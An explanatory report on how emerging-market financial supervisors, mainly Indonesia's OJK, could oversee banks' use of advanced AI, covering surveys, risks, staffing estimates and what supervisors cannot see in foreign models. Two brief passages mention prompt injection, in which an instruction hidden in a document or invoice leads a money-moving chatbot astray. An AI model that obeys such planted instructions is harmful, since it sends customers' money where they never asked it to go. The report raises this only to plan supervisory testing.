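# Can emerging-market regulators supervise advanced AI in their financial systems?

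## What would supervising advanced AI in a financial system involve?

Financial supervisors check that banks, insurers, lenders and payment companies are solvent, control their risks and treat their customers fairly. The supervisor is a public authority, which may be the central bank or a separate agency, and it has the legal power to order a firm to change. In the last few years these firms have adopted advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models, and agents built on them, that write, reason and act across many tasks. A handful of laboratories, most of them in the United States, train the models that the firms use. A supervisor in an emerging market (short for "emerging market and developing economy", the term in World Bank and International Monetary Fund reports) therefore has national powers, but the models in the systems it checks usually come from abroad.

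### The supervisor's ordinary tools

Supervisors work with licences, rules, reported data, examinations and penalties. They shaped all of these around loans and capital, and each fits software differently.

In Indonesia, a bank goes through two licensing steps before it opens, according to a chapter by the law firm ABNR in Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2026* (2025). Applicants first seek approval in principle, submitting the names of the prospective owners, a corporate plan, and their guidelines on risk management, internal control and the IT system. The authority puts the owners, directors and commissioners through a "fit and proper" test of their integrity, finances and competence. Applicants then apply for the business licence with proof of capital and of readiness to operate. The authority has 60 business days for each step. The supervisor therefore sees a new bank's technology on paper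 before the bank opens, but needs another way to learn about any AI model the bank adds later.

From then on, the bank is subject to binding rules and guidance. The authority can punish a bank for breaking a binding rule. In Indonesia, these rules are usually POJK, regulations issued by the Financial Services Authority, such as the 2023 regulation on commercial banks' digital services. Guidance, such as Indonesia's AI governance document for banks, is a published statement of what a supervisor expects and carries no penalty of its own. But a bank that ignores guidance on AI may also be breaking a binding rule on risk management or consumer protection, even if that rule never mentions AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study of 27 emerging-market authorities, gives this overlap as one reason why most of them were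 not rushing to write special AI rules for consumer protection.

Supervisors use reported data and examinations to check whether firms follow the rules. Banks send in figures on liquidity, bad loans and large borrowers at set intervals. Examinations are the supervisor's own inspections, done on site or from those figures. Examiners sample loan files, read committee minutes and compare the manual with what staff do. Some supervisors also use their own software for this, known as supervisory technology or SupTech. Together, these make up audit capacity, the ability to check, directly or through someone trustworthy, whether a firm does what it says. Unlike a loan file, which stays the same after the banker signs it, a chatbot may answer the same question differently an hour later, and its supplier may have replaced the model in between.

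Supervisors' penalties range from warnings and fines to revoking a bank's licence. Day to day, much of their influence comes from moral suasion, which means asking questions and expressing views without imposing a formal penalty. Banks have reason to respond because they will have to deal with the same supervisor again.

Indonesia divides these powers. The Financial Services Authority (Otoritas Jasa Keuangan, or OJK) licenses and examines banks and sets their rules on risk management, governance and money laundering. Bank Indonesia, the central bank, no longer supervises banks but is still responsible for monetary policy, the payment system and macroprudential policy, which concerns the safety of the financial system as a whole. A deposit insurer, LPS, protects savers and takes over failing banks. According to Chambers, a bank that wants to offer e-money, an e-wallet or a payment gateway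 needs a licence from Bank Indonesia as well as one from OJK.

A bank chatbot that can also move money falls under both OJK and Bank Indonesia. If a customer tells it to top up an e-wallet and the money goes to a stranger, OJK would examine whether the bank governed its chatbot properly, while Bank Indonesia would examine whether the payment service worked as it should, and both would want the same logs.

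### What emerging-market firms use AI for

Two surveys give the broadest picture, and they ask different people.

Boeddu and colleagues surveyed 27 supervisory authorities in 2025, 17 of them African and none Indonesian. Twenty-five reported at least early AI adoption in their markets and named the top three uses. Of those 25 authorities, 64% listed customer-service chatbots and virtual assistants, 56% fraud detection, and 40% compliance work such as identity checks and money-laundering reports. Among African authorities, credit scoring and underwriting came second. The study attributes this partly to the number of people without a formal credit history, whom lenders try to assess using other data. About half or more of the authorities put their financial technology companies (fintechs) at a moderate or advanced stage of adoption, while most put their banks at an early stage.

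The ranking reflects supervisors' impressions, and nearly half of the same authorities said they lacked the systems, resources and processes to follow AI in their markets. This probably skews the ranking towards uses the public can see, such as chatbots. Supervisors who cannot monitor closely are likely to undercount models that sort loan applications, which are invisible from outside the bank.

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 203 firms in emerging markets, 44% said they were piloting AI, and another 32% said they were scaling it up or changing their business with it. In rich countries, 51% said they had reached those later stages.

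Agentic AI is an exception to this pattern. An agentic system receives a goal, splits it into steps, calls on tools such as databases or payment functions, and adjusts based on the results. In emerging markets, 55% of firms surveyed were at least piloting such systems, against 51% in advanced economies. The Centre suspects that its sample explains the lead, because more of its emerging-market respondents were fintechs. Even so, the figure makes it hard to assume that agents will reach poorer countries later.

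The Centre gives separate emerging-market figures only for the five uses of AI where the gap with advanced economies was widest. Among emerging-market firms, 74% had reached the pilot stage or beyond in software development (86% in advanced economies), 53% in investment research (69%) and 35% in tools for trading and portfolios (48%). For other uses, the Centre gives only pooled figures, which are 74% of all firms for customer support, 57% for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk and 52% for money-laundering and identity checks. If the narrowest of the five widest gaps is 12 points, the gap for any other use can be no larger. Since emerging-market firms make up 58% of the sample, their own figures for those uses should be within about five points of the pooled ones.

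The two surveys' figures for fraud detection, 56% and 57%, aren't comparable, because one is the share of supervisors who named it among their country's top uses and the other is the share of firms trying it. The Cambridge figures are also probably too high, because firms answered voluntarily through partner networks and rated themselves. The Centre acknowledges that the firms keenest on AI may have been more likely to reply. The questionnaire was available in ten languages, but not in Indonesian.

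The evidence for Indonesia comes from what banks tell the press. Putri (2026), in *Perbankan Memperluas Penggunaan AI, Ini Manfaat yang Bisa Dirasakan Nasabah*, an article in the business daily Kontan, describes banks extending AI from chatbots to account opening, transaction pattern analysis, credit assessment and risk management. Opening an account through Bank Central Asia's (BCA) app took 16 minutes at launch, then eight, and now takes four; director Vera Eve Lim thinks two is possible. Bank Jago, a digital bank, has set aside Rp5 billion for AI. Mayasari (2026), in *CIMB Niaga Ungkap Strategi AI Amankan Transaksi Nasabah di OCTO*, reports that CIMB Niaga uses AI to spot abnormal transactions in its OCTO service. Mayasari (2026), in *BNC*, reports that Bank Neo Commerce talks about using AI to recognise patterns and identify potential risks.

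Bank Jago's budget comes to roughly $280,000 at September's exchange rate. That is more than most firms in the Cambridge survey spend on AI, since 53% of them spend less than $100,000 a year. A bank that replaces its core computer system produces tenders, contracts and board papers that a supervisor can hardly miss, but a subscription to a foreign model may produce only an invoice.

### Three layers

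What a customer meets as one chatbot has three layers, and different people are responsible for each.

A foundation model is a large general model on which other firms build applications. Its developer trains it once on a large amount of text, code or other data, which few companies can afford to do, and customers then adapt it to many tasks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that economists at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, describe a supply chain of five parts: chips, cloud services, training data, foundation models and user-facing applications. For a bank in Jakarta, most of the chain before the application is in other countries. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the cloud service.

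The application is what the bank, or a software vendor working for it, builds on the model. It consists of written instructions to the model, a connection to the bank's records, and a set of functions that the model may call, such as "show balance" or "make transfer". Whoever builds the application decides how much it may do alone. Of 143 AI vendors in the Cambridge survey, 21% said that their most autonomous product only makes recommendations, 29% that it acts once a person approves, 26% that it acts while a person can step in, and 24% that it acts without human involvement.

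The bank adds its own controls around the application: transfer limits, a confirmation step, logs, staff who watch for odd behaviour and can switch the system off, a complaints desk, and the contract with the provider. It also uses these controls to manage third-party risk, the danger that an outside supplier's failure or conduct will harm the bank.

A customer types "send two million to my sister" into a bank's AI application. The application forwards the message to a foundation model, possibly in a data centre abroad, along with the bank's instructions and the customer's list of saved payees. The model sends back a request to call the transfer function, with an amount and an account number. The controls check the amount against the limit, ask the customer for a PIN and log the event before the money moves.

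The model, the application and the bank's controls can each introduce a mistake. The model may pick the wrong sister. The application may give it access to every payee the bank has on file instead of only that customer's. The controls may ask for the PIN without showing the recipient's name, so the customer confirms an error without seeing it. From outside, all three look like "the chatbot sent my money to the wrong person", but a confirmation screen that showed the recipient's name would help catch the first two as well. The bank's controls are therefore especially important to a supervisor who cannot inspect the model.

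Regulators and firms disagree about who should answer for such a mistake. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of firms did. A larger share of firms preferred to decide responsibility case by case.

### How the harm arises

**Wrongful refusal of credit** mostly arises domestically. A lender trains a scoring model on its past borrowers, and the model learns which recorded traits went with repayment. Someone with few records, such as a market trader who deals in cash, scores badly or gets no score because the data contain nothing that distinguishes a reliable trader from an unreliable one. The lender refuses the loan, so the trader never builds a repayment record, and the next version of the model learns from data with the same gap. Staff of CGAP, a body that works on poor people's access to finance, call such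 people "connected but invisible" in their contribution to the Cambridge report, because they live partly online but do not appear in lenders' data.

A bank can do this for years without noticing. About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge survey do not monitor their AI for bias, and only half use any method for explaining a model's output. The World Bank study mentions an African authority that knew firms were using AI heavily in underwriting and had seen complaints, but had not yet decided how to respond. The data, the cut-off score and the missing appeal procedure are all domestic. The foreign model is involved only where a bank uses it to read documents or weigh applications, in which case judgments learned largely from other countries' text become part of an Indonesian loan decision.

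Fraud is the AI risk to consumers that worries supervisors most. Of the 27 authorities in the World Bank survey, 59% rated AI-related frauds and scams a high risk to consumers, and a similar share found them very challenging to supervise. AI makes impersonation easy. Criminals who once telephoned victims one at a time can now generate a relative's voice or a bank officer's face, and can find targets through social media. Because victims make the payments themselves, using their own passwords and devices, the payments pass the bank's ordinary checks.

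The AI tools criminals use may come from anywhere, but they do not arrive through the bank's own AI supplier, and a bank that uses no AI is just as exposed. But the account that receives the money is usually domestic. Criminals move funds through "mule accounts", which other people hold on their behalf, and one regulator in the World Bank study already uses AI to find these accounts and to judge how well each bank deals with them. If a chatbot can move money, criminals can also deceive it instead of the customer, for example by hiding an instruction in a document that the customer asks it to process.

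**AI-assisted cyberattack** also comes from outside the three layers. Attackers use AI to find weak points faster, write code that exploits them and probe many systems at once. Banks may add weak points themselves by using AI to write more software than people can review line by line. In April 2026 the Cambridge report cited the AI company Anthropic's disclosures about its Mythos model as a sign that coming models would be extremely capable at exploiting software flaws.

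By September Indonesia's authorities were treating the threat as current. *OJK Ungkap 3 Tantangan yang Mengintai Bank Digital* (Tesaloni, 2026) reports that Dian Ediana Rae, OJK's chief of banking supervision, drew attention to a number of recent cyberattacks and frauds in the banking industry. Less than two weeks later, *Risiko AI Meningkat, Bank Indonesia Perkuat Keamanan Sistem Keuangan Digital* (Waluyo, 2026) described Bank Indonesia strengthening the security of digital payments against advanced AI threats. Officials' warnings are weaker evidence than a count of incidents and their causes, but they do show where the authorities think the danger is. Supervising banks' use of AI would do little to reduce that danger, and the remedies are mostly ordinary cybersecurity measures.

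**Failure of a shared provider** is a risk that comes with imported models. If many banks build on the same foundation model or cloud service, an outage, a break-in, a faulty update or a commercial decision to withdraw the service affects all of them at once. Losing a customer-service chatbot is a nuisance, but if fraud screening depends on the same supplier, every affected bank has to choose between holding up payments and letting them through unchecked. The conditions for this already exist, since 74% of the emerging-market firms in the Cambridge survey use OpenAI's models. The dependence can also be domestic, as Dian complained that some of Indonesia's digital banks still run on infrastructure belonging to others, including their parent companies.

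**Many firms acting alike** is the least visible risk. Models from the same maker, trained on the same material, tend to give similar answers to similar questions. Suppose several banks ask such a model, built abroad, which small businesses look shaky after a rise in fuel prices, and all of them cut lending to road hauliers in the same month. Each decision may be prudent alone, but together they push sound hauliers into default and damage the domestic economy. The defaults then appear to confirm the model's advice. The same thing can happen faster in financial markets, where firms may all sell the same assets at once.

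Nobody can yet say how likely herding is. Only 20% of regulators and 19% of firms in the Cambridge survey picked market herding as a leading risk, and trading tools are among the uses where emerging markets trail furthest. In these markets, herding looks more likely to arise through credit than through trading. It is also hard for examiners to detect, because an inspection of any one bank would find nothing wrong.

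The survey's respondents ranked data privacy as their top concern, with unreliable output just behind. Both add to the risks above, because stolen customer data make impersonation easier and a model that invents an account number can cause a payment error if controls are weak.

### Five supervisory tasks

Supervising advanced AI in a financial system would involve five tasks, and the money-moving chatbot illustrates each one.

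*Supervisors would need to know where AI is used.* OJK would need a record showing that the bank runs the chatbot, which model and version it uses, who supplied them, how many customers use it, and above all whether it can only answer questions or can also make transfers, and up to what amount. One bank could provide this on a form, but the record becomes more useful as more banks fill it in the same way, because only a list covering the whole market would reveal that nine banks depend on one provider, or that a dozen lenders use the same source to assess road hauliers. Keeping the record accurate is the hard part, because a chatbot that could only show balances in March may be able to pay bills by June, after an update that the bank regards as routine.

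*Judging the firm's controls* is the closest of the five tasks to what bank examiners already do, and it needs more knowledge of banking than of machine learning. Examiners would ask who approved the chatbot and on what evidence, what its transfer limit is, whether the customer sees the recipient's name before confirming, and who can shut it off outside business hours. They would then check a week of logs to see whether the limit held. A known weakness is that examiners short of time may check only the bank's policy document, which can be excellent even when the chatbot ignores it.

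*The supervisor tests what the system does* instead of asking about it. For a chatbot, the supervisor opens test accounts and sends ordinary instructions, ambiguous ones, some in regional languages, and some with a hidden command planted in an invoice. It then counts how often money goes where it should not. For credit, it submits pairs of applications that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's district, and compares the decisions.

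A supervisor can easily underestimate how many test transfers it needs. If the chatbot misdirects a fraction *p* of transfers, the chance that *n* independent test transfers all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the supervisor needs about 3,000 transfers without a mistake, because a chatbot with exactly that error rate would pass such a test only 5% of the time. Three hundred clean transfers would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below one in a hundred. At a bank whose chatbot handles 100,000 transfers a day, that would still allow up to a thousand errors daily. The results also apply only to the version tested. After the provider changes the model, the supervisor knows less about its error rate and has no easy way to tell how much less.

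*Supervision would involve learning how the underlying model was built and changed.* For the chatbot, supervisors would need to know what the developer trained the model on, how well it handles Indonesian, what the developer's safety tests showed about hidden instructions, and what changed between versions. Outside testing can provide some of this information, but it cannot show what a model will do in situations nobody thought to test, or explain why a chatbot that behaved well in May misbehaves in July. The people who could explain the change work for the provider, and the bank may know no more than the supervisor.

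The supervisor must be able to compel correction when the chatbot fails. OJK can tell the bank to switch off transfers, lower the limit, add a confirmation screen or repay customers who lost money, and can threaten the bank's licence if it refuses. These remedies apply to the application and the controls. If the fault is in the model, OJK can at most require the bank to work around it, press its supplier or stop using the product. According to Chambers, Indonesian banking law covers only activity inside the country and entities that are established or in fact do business there. It is unclear whether that includes a laboratory that sells access to its model from a data centre abroad, and a bank with a faulty chatbot will need to know long before a court decides.

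## How much staff, money and skill do emerging-market supervisors have?

All five supervisory tasks take staff time, and testing a chatbot also takes skills that few bank examiners have. Emerging-market supervisors say they are short of staff and skills. But on fairly cautious assumptions, reviewing one AI application a year at each of Indonesia's main commercial banks would take only about 16 full-time people. About half would have to be AI specialists, who are the hardest staff for supervisors to hire and keep.

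### What supervisors say about themselves

In the World Bank survey, 13 of 27 authorities felt ill-equipped to follow AI in their markets, and none strongly agreed that they had what they needed. The question covered systems, resources and processes together, so the answers don't show whether an authority lacked data, analysts or both. Boeddu and colleagues note that the shortage was more common in Africa, where 53% of authorities reported it, against 40% elsewhere. Those percentages represent nine of 17 authorities and four of ten, so the gap would have almost disappeared if two African authorities had answered differently.

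The same authorities named their five main obstacles to using AI in their own supervisory work. Eighteen of the 27 listed skills gaps and workforce readiness, and 13 listed budget and resource constraints. Skills were the top obstacle among the African authorities, with 12 of 17 listing them.

In a larger survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 130 regulators, 79 in emerging markets and 51 in advanced economies, what limited their ability to monitor AI in finance. The regulators could choose several answers.

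| Constraint on monitoring AI | Emerging markets | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 75% | 57% |
| Too little technical expertise in AI | 62% | 41% |
| Too few tools, or weak infrastructure and data standards | 48% | 35% |
| No standard measures of fairness, explainability or risk | 43% | 39% |
| Too little funding | 38% | 20% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 29% | 22% |
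| Legal or jurisdictional uncertainty | 24% | 25% |
| Reluctant or unresponsive firms | 8% | 8% |

The two groups differ most on expertise and money. They hardly differ on legal uncertainty or the lack of standard measures, which a single authority could not fix by hiring. Very few regulators in either group complained that firms would not cooperate. That may be because firms are willing to talk, or because most authorities have not yet asked for anything firms would be reluctant to provide.

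Here too, more of the emerging-market authorities said they lacked AI expertise (49) than funding (30), so at least 19 reported a shortage of expertise but not of funds. Some may have the money but be unable to find the people or pay them enough. Others may treat their budget as fixed and not think of it as a constraint.

If the regulators were random samples, the gaps in expertise and funding would be a little over twice their standard error, the typical size of a difference produced by chance. The gap in tools would be about one and a half times its standard error, which is weaker evidence. But the regulators chose whether to answer, and only 16 of the 130 came from Asia and the Pacific. The Centre also counts every country the World Bank classes as high-income as an advanced economy, including the Gulf states and Chile.

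A third survey, the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, comes from the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report in an article for the financial-data company S&P Global that 56% of the 148 supervisors surveyed had limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation of any kind, and 54% lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about eight points either way. The figures combine rich and poor countries, so the emerging-market shares are probably higher. Digital Transformation Solutions also helped write the article and owns an online catalogue of supervisory software, so it has some interest in describing supervisors as behind.

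The 54% matches the Cambridge Centre's result, in which 70 of 130 regulators reported too little technical expertise in AI. The match is weaker confirmation than two independent surveys would give, because many authorities may have answered both. The surveys date from about the same time, and both have organisers at the University of Cambridge.

The *State of SupTech Report* bases its findings about capacity on 148 supervisors, fewer than its overall coverage might suggest. Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, describes the report as a four-year view drawing on 312 authorities in 172 countries.

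### What the answers leave out

In the Cambridge survey, 10% of emerging-market regulators had scaled up AI in their own work or changed the organisation around it, compared with 33% in advanced economies. Another 27% were running pilots, compared with 43% in advanced economies. The remaining 50 of the 79 emerging-market authorities had got no further than exploring the technology.

Fernández and colleagues argue that adopting AI slowly could leave supervisors less able to assess the models that banks use. This makes sense where supervisors use AI in similar ways to banks. For example, an authority that has built a chatbot and seen it make up a regulation will know what to ask a bank about its chatbot. Boeddu and colleagues suggest that such experience may be one reason why more than half of the authorities in their study already rated inaccurate information as at least a medium risk to consumers.

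Most use is much more ordinary, however. In the World Bank survey, 74% of authorities said their staff already used generative AI to some extent, most commonly for drafting and summarising. Summarising board minutes with a chatbot teaches an examiner little about testing a credit model, and an examiner who has never used a chatbot could still discover that a bank's transfer limit does not work. Authorities' own use of AI is therefore a poor measure of their ability to examine it, and the questions about constraints are a better one.

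Those questions have a different weakness: authorities assess themselves, and nobody checks their answers. A supervisor that has never tried to examine an AI system may feel fairly comfortable because it hasn't yet found out what it lacks. Twelve of the 79 emerging-market regulators in the Cambridge survey reported no major constraints. They may be the best staffed, or they may not have started supervising AI. A test of ability would give examiners from several authorities the same faulty chatbot and count the faults they found.

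The surveys also have no common measure of "limited resources". One authority may mean that it has three data scientists and wants ten, while another may still be doing its basic work by hand. Mongolia's Financial Regulatory Commission asked for help from Regnology, which sells regulatory reporting software. *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers* (Wellington and Resch, 2025) reports that Regnology found many manual steps, few checks on data quality and core tasks that ran on Excel. Staff handled risk assessments and complaints without digital systems. "As a developing country, we continually face resource constraints," said Batchimeg Batbold, who runs the commission's sandbox unit, where firms can test new products under supervision. An authority in that position would struggle to keep an up-to-date list of banks' AI systems, which is the simplest of the five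 tasks.

Supervisors in rich markets also have gaps in funding and training. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, surveyed 49 authorities in early 2025. According to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026), they covered more than 75% of the world's securities market by value. Disruption Banking reports that funding gaps were slowing these authorities' plans for advanced analytics and that their staff training relied heavily on online and ad hoc courses.

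### OJK's workload and income

OJK supervises insurers, pension funds, finance companies and online lenders as well as banks. One member of its board is responsible for capital markets, financial derivatives and the carbon exchange, according to Bank Indonesia's *Pengumuman Seleksi Pemilihan Calon Pengganti Anggota Dewan Komisioner Otoritas Jasa Keuangan*, a notice inviting applications for board seats in early 2026. Any AI specialists OJK hires for banking would therefore face requests from the rest of the organisation.

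Commercial banks alone account for more than 93 of the institutions OJK supervises. VOI's *OJK Survey* reports that 93 commercial banks, holding 94.17% of all commercial-bank assets, took part in OJK's regular survey of bankers' expectations in January 2026. Other banks held the remaining 5.83%.

OJK's income comes largely from levies on the firms it supervises. OJK (2026) reported a deficit in its audited accounts for 2025. It attributes the deficit partly to costs that required no cash payment that year, such as depreciation and staff's future retirement benefits, and partly to a change in how it collects levies. OJK says the deficit does not only reflect a smaller budget or a lack of cash, so its finances may have tightened somewhat, but the deficit alone does not show whether it could afford more specialists.

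The change in levies may affect hiring more than the deficit does. A regulation from Kemenkeu, Indonesia's Ministry of Finance, defines OJK's annual work plan and budget. It also defines non-tax state revenue, meaning charges that people and firms pay to the central government and that the government manages through the state budget. Having both definitions in one regulation suggests that OJK's levies now pass through the state budget before OJK can spend them. If so, the ministry's timetable and approval directly affect how quickly OJK can add staff.

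Brazil's central bank is a useful comparison because it supervises more firms and has worked with AI for longer. It supervises close to 1,900 entities, according to Boeddu and colleagues, and since 2018 its supervision departments have developed around 40 AI prototypes with support from its IT department. This work has given Brazil a group of supervisors who have built models and seen them fail. The central bank still does not try to inspect every firm closely, and some of the resulting tools help it monitor lower-risk firms that may not be a priority for thorough inspection.

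The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is an example of what a better-funded supervisor can do. Since 2020 it has built shared databases and a digital platform for its supervisors. It puts IT experts, supervisors, statisticians and outside consultants into mixed teams, regularly trains staff and managers, and works with universities. An emerging-market authority could copy the mixed teams fairly cheaply, but it would still have to find the IT experts and statisticians.

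Supervising AI requires staff who can read a bank's test results critically or run their own tests. Total headcount is a poor basis for comparing these authorities, because it includes lawyers, accountants and staff who never examine a bank. It is more useful to estimate how many people with these skills OJK would need, based on the work involved.

### How many days would the reviews take?

Suppose OJK reviewed the riskiest AI application at each of the 93 banks once a year. At many banks this would be something like the chatbot that can move money. A bank examiner and an AI specialist would do each review together. The day counts are assumptions for a bank that cooperates and keeps usable logs.

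| Step | Examiner's days | Specialist's days |
|---|---|---|
| Request and read the documents | 2 | 2 |
| Interview staff and check the controls | 3 | 1 |
| Check a week of logs | 1 | 2 |
| Build and run tests | 1 | 5 |
| Write up the findings and discuss them with the bank | 4 | 1 |
| Check later that the bank made the corrections | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **12** |

The five-day figure for specialist testing assumes that OJK already has a standard set of test instructions and that an AI coding tool writes most of the software to run them. Testing would take longer at the first few banks. The table also leaves out travel, legal disputes and the time senior staff would spend approving the findings.

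Each review takes 25 days of staff time, so 93 reviews take 2,325 days. A year has about 260 weekdays. Public holidays and leave might reduce that to 230, and training, meetings and urgent work elsewhere might leave 150 days for reviews. At 150 days per person, the reviews would need 15.5 full-time staff, made up of about eight examiners and seven to eight specialists.

The examiners' part of the work looks manageable. The reviews would take about 8% of their time if OJK had 100 bank examiners, and less than 3% if it had 300. Examiners would have less time to check loans and liquidity, but a supervisor could reasonably decide that a chatbot with access to customers' money justifies the reviews.

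The number of banks the programme can review depends on how many specialists it has. Two specialists have 300 review days a year between them, enough for 25 banks, so reviewing all 93 would take them almost four years. Four specialists could review 50 banks a year, and eight could review them all.

These figures also hold only if each application stays the same after its review, which is unlikely. If the provider changes the underlying model three times a year and the specialist repeats the log check and the tests each time, the work per bank rises by 21 days to 33 days.

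| AI specialists | Banks covered in a year, one review each | Banks covered if three model changes each lead to new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 50 | 18 |
| 8 | all 93 | 36 |

OJK would need between 20 and 21 specialists to run the repeat tests at all 93 banks. The examiners' workload would barely change, because most of what they check (who approved the system, whether the limits hold, how the bank handles complaints) depends little on which version of the model is running.

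Other assumptions change the total a lot. If OJK only read documents and wrote a report, each review would take nine days and the programme would need fewer than six people, but nobody would have checked the chatbot itself. If OJK reviewed ten applications at each bank instead of one, it would need 155 people. If Brazil's central bank reviewed one application at each of its 1,900 entities, at the same 25 days per review, it would need about 317 people, including 152 specialists.

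A supervisor would therefore have to choose which banks to focus on. The obvious choice is the largest 25, which would include most customers. But small digital banks may give their systems more freedom, and the Cambridge survey found 57% of fintechs at least piloting agentic AI, against 45% of traditional institutions. OJK could reserve part of its specialists' time for small banks whose chatbots can make payments, but it would first need to identify them.

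### Hiring and keeping specialists

Eight specialists is a small team, and their salaries are unlikely to be the largest financial obstacle. Bank Jago's AI budget of Rp5 billion would pay each of them about Rp52 million a month for a year, and Bank Jago is just one digital bank in the whole industry that OJK supervises.

Authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that experienced technology professionals, especially in AI, were scarce and that the private sector competed hard for them. Some added that lower public salaries and a reputation for excessive bureaucracy put applicants off. Boeddu and colleagues give no figures for the pay gap, so it is hard to say how much higher pay would help. In the Cambridge survey, 41% of firms named AI talent as a problem in adopting AI, and banks that are short of specialists have good reason to recruit them from supervisors.

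Many authorities could afford to match the banks' pay for eight specialists if they could set those salaries separately. But public bodies usually pay by grade, so raising a whole grade to attract eight people would mean paying hundreds more. Paying a young engineer more than the head of a supervision department would also set an awkward precedent. An authority could create a separate pay scale for specialists, hire them on fixed contracts or offer things that banks do not, such as the chance to see how a whole industry uses AI. Some authorities already appeal to the public purpose of the work when they recruit.

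Annual budgets add to hiring delays. Suppose an authority settles next year's posts in October, and in February several banks launch chatbots that can make payments. Unless the authority can move money within its budget, it will request new posts in October and start recruiting in January, almost a year after it saw the need. The specialist might arrive that spring, by which time the banks may have changed models several times. A reserve for unplanned technical hires or permission to turn a vacant administrative post into a specialist one would shorten the wait.

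Training existing staff avoids part of this problem, and most of the authorities that Boeddu and colleagues interviewed were focusing on it. Some were also moving people with IT backgrounds into supervisory teams. An examiner who already knows how banks hide problems can learn to read logs and question a validation report. Learning to design tests for a chatbot takes longer, and some examiners will never want to do it. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators named a lack of AI training and capacity building as a problem in adopting AI, compared with 17% of firms, the widest gap between the two groups.

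Disruption Banking reports that IOSCO's securities regulators were putting outside hiring ahead of building skills internally, and that IOSCO saw a need for more structured, long-term workforce planning. Outside hires bring skills sooner, but if they work alone, their knowledge leaves with them, and occasional courses will not replace it.

A small team is also vulnerable to departures. If one of four specialists leaves for a bank, the team can review 37 banks a year instead of 50. If recruiting a replacement takes six months and training takes another six, the authority loses a year of one specialist's reviews. Pairing each specialist with an examiner, as assumed in the day counts, reduces the loss slightly, because the examiner will remember what the tests found and what each bank promised to fix.

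An authority that buys the missing skills from a consultancy or software company still needs someone who can judge what it is buying. Nine of the 17 African authorities in the World Bank survey put a lack of expertise to assess vendors' AI tools among their top five risks. One African authority had outsourced the trial version of its chatbot because it lacked the expertise to build one. Boeddu and colleagues found that emerging-market authorities depend more on outside suppliers than their richer counterparts do, and often have less time to experiment.

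Turnover also affects senior posts. In February and March 2026, the selection committee for OJK's board took applications to replace the chair, deputy chair and head of capital-markets supervision. A new chair may have other priorities and could easily postpone a plan to hire AI specialists, because nobody outside would notice for a while. Dian Ediana Rae, the chief of banking supervision, was not among those being replaced and still held the post in September.

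## What can a supervisor find out about a model built abroad?

Suppose OJK has hired its AI specialists and sends one of them, with a bank examiner, to a mid-sized bank in Jakarta. The bank has built a loan assistant for small businesses. A batik seller in Pekalongan applying to borrow Rp50 million fills in a form, uploads six months of account statements and writes a few lines about what the money is for. The bank's software combines these with its own instructions into a prompt, the text a model responds to, and sends it over the internet to a foundation model that an American company runs. The model returns a recommendation to approve or refuse the loan, with reasons. A loan officer makes the final decision, but an officer with forty applications waiting will usually follow the recommendation.

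The specialist has the harder job, because neither OJK nor the bank can look inside the model.

### What the bank can see

The bank knows a fair amount about its assistant. It wrote the instructions, chose which customer data to send, and can save every prompt and answer. It also has the contract, the results of any tests it ran before launch, and the safety report the developer publishes with the model.

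The supervisor does not have the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine the model's answers. It also doesn't know in any detail which texts the developer trained the model on, so it can't tell whether they included much about Indonesian small businesses. It sees only the internal tests that the developer chooses to publish, and it may not know when the provider changes the model.

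| Information | What the bank has | What OJK can get from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and logs | Everything it saves | The same, on request |
| The bank's own tests | Full results | Often a summary, unless OJK asks for the cases |
| Contract with the provider | Full text | A copy |
| Developer's safety report | The public version | The public version |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing |
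| Training data | A general description at most | The same |
| Developer's full internal tests | Published extracts | The same |
| Unannounced updates | Whatever its own checks detect | Whatever the bank notices and reports |

Whether OJK could legally demand more from the provider is a separate question. Even the upper half of the table depends on which records the bank keeps and for how long. If the bank saves recommendations but not prompts, or deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody can reconstruct a refusal made in March when the customer complains in July.

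*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the records a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision by an AI agent that trades securities. Most of them apply to lending too. For the batik seller, they would include the documents the assistant used and when it received them, the model version and settings, the answer, and whether the loan officer changed it. None of the studies the paper reviews recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. Those were mostly research projects, and banks keep stricter records, but software that a bank buys from a start-up may have the same gaps. OJK could fix much of this at little cost by telling banks which records to keep.

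### When the model changes without notice

A bank usually selects a model by entering its name in the software. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases that the provider points to whichever version it currently recommends. According to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. DeepSeek published release notes for those changes. A silent update, by contrast, changes how the system behaves without any public notice that links the change to a version and a date.

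Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about such changes. All nine offer model names with version numbers or dates. Five explain in their product documentation how to stay on a fixed version, and two publish a list of the version each alias currently refers to. Seven publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the fixed version it tested, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. No provider gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering their questions is the one in the safety report.

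Even when the model version is fixed, a provider can change its safety filters, hidden instructions or request routing. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the loan assistant might respond differently depending on where the bank buys the same GPT-5 model. One person scored the providers and a co-author checked the evidence, so a few scores might be off by a point. The zero is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

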